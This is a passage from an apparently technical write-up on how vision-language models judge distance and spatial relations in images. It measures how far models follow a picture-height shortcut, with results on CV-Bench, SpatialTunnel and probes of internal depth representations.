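The second input contains nearly everything needed, but a model still has to convert pixels and distances into widths on the ground. Most of the gap still disappears with this input, so the main difficulty must be getting measurements and distances from the picture.

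Given ground coordinates and a numerical definition of each relation, the three models answered 99.0% to 100% of the 600 items correctly, so they could apply all five relations once they had the layout. This result is limited because the labels come from the same coordinates and definitions, which reduces the task to arithmetic. But it rules out an inability to do that arithmetic as the reason the models fail on pictures. Five other models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-VL-235B, stayed below 70% even with coordinates, so Dan did not interpret their gaps.

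The definitions mattered most for "between". With coordinates alone, the three models still had gaps of +28, +23 and +10 points on this relation, and adding the definition eliminated them. Part of the original gap therefore came from a looser interpretation of the word, just as people may call a clock "left of" a chair when SSTD's wedge rule rejects it.

In another test of "between", GPT-5.5 followed a picture-plane rule almost exactly. Dan gave the models the definition, which refers to angles on the ground, and the pixel where each object meets the ground, but no picture. On 99.2% of the items, GPT-5.5 gave the same answer as applying the definition to angles in the picture. When Dan added the formula for converting pixels to ground positions, GPT-5.5 got every item right.

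### What the models draw

Dan also asked the models to estimate each object's position as seen from above. The resulting maps mostly had the objects in the right order of distance but too close together in depth. Dan measured this by dividing each map's spread in depth by its spread in width and comparing the result with the true layout. An accurate map has a ratio of 1, while one that copies positions from the picture typically has a ratio of 0.61 on the medium level. GPT-5.5's maps had a ratio of 0.61, Gemini's 0.63 and Opus 5.5's 0.83.

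If m is a map's ratio and c is the ratio for a copy of the picture, the share of the picture's distortion that the model corrects is

ln(m/c) / ln(1/c),

which is 0 for a copy and 1 for an accurate map. Opus 5.5's maps typically scored 0.60 and GPT-5.5's −0.01. People who judge the shapes of objects on real ground with one eye score about 0.5 by Dan's reading of older experiments, so even a competent observer corrects only part of the distortion.

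The flattened maps barely predicted which of the "fits" items a model would get wrong when the rule was wrong. The maps may therefore not cause the wrong answers, and both may be separate results of the same difficulty.

### Are the rule-wrong items just harder?

A positive gap doesn't prove that a model uses the rule. If the items where the rule fails are harder for other reasons, a model that estimates the layout without the rule but makes random errors will also do worse on them.

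Dan therefore estimated how large the gap would be between items of equal difficulty. The statistical model accounted for how close each item was to the decision threshold, how much of the objects was hidden, how small they looked, how many there were, the camera's angle, and whether the program had constructed the arrangement. On the medium level, the gaps on "fits" fell to +24 for Opus 5.5, +56 for GPT-5.5 and +29 for Gemini, all still clearly above zero. On the easy level, the gaps for Opus 5.5 and Gemini were no longer distinguishable from zero.

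GPT-5.5's score of 33% on "fits" is further evidence that its errors are systematic. If the items were only harder, the model would have to guess more often, which should lower its accuracy on balanced true/false statements towards 50%, but not below it. The model could be applying the rule, or its estimates of the layout could be consistently too flat.

However, the gaps are concentrated in close calls. Dan divided the items for each relation except "touching" into thirds by their distance from the decision threshold. In the third with the closest calls, the gaps on the medium level were +33 for Opus 5.5, +42 for GPT-5.5 and +39 for Gemini. In the third with the clearest cases, they were 0, +9 and +3. A program that only compared pixels would have a gap of 100 in every third. The models seem to use both some knowledge of the layout and the appearance of the picture, and to rely on appearance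 most in close calls.

People might do something similar. Dan did not test anyone on these pictures, so it is unknown how large a gap a person would have.

### The same test on photographs

CV-Bench has 600 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera and 600 about which is closer to a third object. Dan compared the answers to the first set with the rule that the object with the lower box is closer, and the answers to the second with the rule that the object nearer to the third object in the picture is also nearer to it in the scene.

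| | Camera distance: accuracy (%) | Camera distance: gap | Distance to third object: accuracy (%) | Distance to third object: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.2 | +10 | 95.3 | +19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0 | +18 | 90.3 | +48 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.7 | +22 | 91.7 | +28 |
| Items on which the rule is wrong | 88 of 600 | | 119 of 600 | |

GPT-5.5 made 58 errors on the second set, 57 of them on the 119 items where the rule was wrong. Its accuracy was 52% on those items and 99.8% on the rest. The overall score of 90.3% does not show this difference.

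Another check is how strongly a model's answers correlate with the rule. If a model answered everything correctly, this correlation would match that of the correct answers, which is 0.60 for the second set. GPT-5.5's answers had a correlation of 0.79, so they followed the rule more closely than the correct answers do. The excess was small for questions about distance from the camera, where the correlation was 0.73 to 0.75 for the three models' answers and 0.71 for the correct answers.

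These gaps are upper limits on the rule's influence, because Dan did not adjust them for difficulty and CV-Bench's skewed answers could also contribute to them. In a small test with rendered objects on pedestals, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 each identified the closer object on all 16 items where height in the picture was misleading, and Gemini did so on 15. The three models evidently don't follow the height rule when they can see what the objects are standing on.

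### Higher in the picture, further away

Many open models do treat height in the picture as distance. On EmbSpatial-Bench, *Why Far Looks Up* gives an accuracy of 73.3% for Qwen3-VL-235B when the further object was higher in the picture and 41.7% when it was lower. The researchers then trained three smaller models on up to two million spatial questions from existing datasets. The table compares each model before this training and after two million examples, again on EmbSpatial-Bench:

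| Model | Rule right, before → after (%) | Rule wrong, before → after (%) | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 → 65.3 | 34.9 → 39.5 | 28.6 → 25.8 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 → 60.7 | 27.1 → 41.1 | 21.9 → 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 → 60.9 | 32.6 → 24.0 | 22.1 → 36.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, the bias intensifies with more data even as overall accuracy improves. In these figures, only Qwen2.5-VL-3B fits that description. The other two models' gaps widened with smaller amounts of training but ended slightly smaller than they started. NVILA's gap, for instance, reached 42.2 points after 80,000 examples. The figures are imprecise because the rule gives the wrong answer on only 129 items.

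A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. On CV-Bench's depth questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's gap shrank from 20.1 to 8.2 points because its accuracy where the rule was right fell from 75.5% to 62.0%. Its accuracy where the rule was wrong hardly changed, going from 55.4% to 53.8%.

SpatialTunnel is a set of rendered images of a square corridor, designed to separate height from distance completely. Each image shows two objects at fixed distances from the camera, placed anywhere on the floor, walls or ceiling. More distant objects appear higher in the image if they are on the floor but lower if they are on the ceiling, so height alone doesn't indicate distance. Each object moves through 16 positions around the corridor, giving 256 arrangements with the same correct answer.

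GPT-5.2 was right on 67.3% of the SpatialTunnel questions where the height rule was right and 55.2% of those where it was wrong. With reasoning turned on, the figures rose to 98.0% and 92.2%. Reasoning narrowed the gap, as in *CueClash*, and here it also removed most of the errors. Gemini-2.5-Pro did slightly better where the rule was wrong.

In another version of the corridor, the researchers changed the objects' sizes instead of their positions. Training on two million examples raised NVILA's average score from 51.5% to 82.8%. Its score on scenes where size was a misleading guide to distance rose from 48.7% to 68.9%, but the gap between those scenes and the ones where size was a good guide also grew, from 4.3 to 20.7 points. A model that guesses has almost no gap, so the gap tends to grow when a model starts to learn anything at all, even though a wider gap looks like greater reliance on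 a shortcut. Accuracy on the items where the rule is wrong is the better measure of whether training has helped.

### Depth information that doesn't reach the answer

A model that follows the height rule may still have worked out which object is closer. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* tested eleven models on rendered scenes in which the height rule gives the wrong answer. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B was right on only 7.4% of them, so it followed the rule almost every time. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 42.8%.

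The researchers then looked for depth information in Qwen3-VL-8B's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each part of the image. They averaged these numbers over each object, subtracted one object's average from the other's, and trained a simple classifier to predict from the result which object was closer. In the training scenes, neither size nor height predicted distance, so the classifier couldn't learn those rules. It was right on 99.0% of the misleading scenes.

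This complicates the conclusion that models fail to recover the layout from the picture, at least for open models. Qwen3-VL-8B had enough information to get the order of the objects right, but its answers often didn't reflect it. Dan found something similar in Qwen3-VL-4B, whose internal representations predicted the objects' depths much better than its drawn maps did. But a program given only exact pixel measurements could predict depth about as well, so the model may have stored a good description of the picture without working out the scene.

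The researchers got more direct evidence by changing the representations. They strengthened the difference the classifier had identified, without telling the model the correct answer, and Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the misleading scenes rose from 42.8% to 71.4%. In photographs where height was misleading, the model's accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 80.6%. The same change made almost no difference for Gemma-4-12B on those photographs, so better use of existing depth information won't correct every model that follows the rule.
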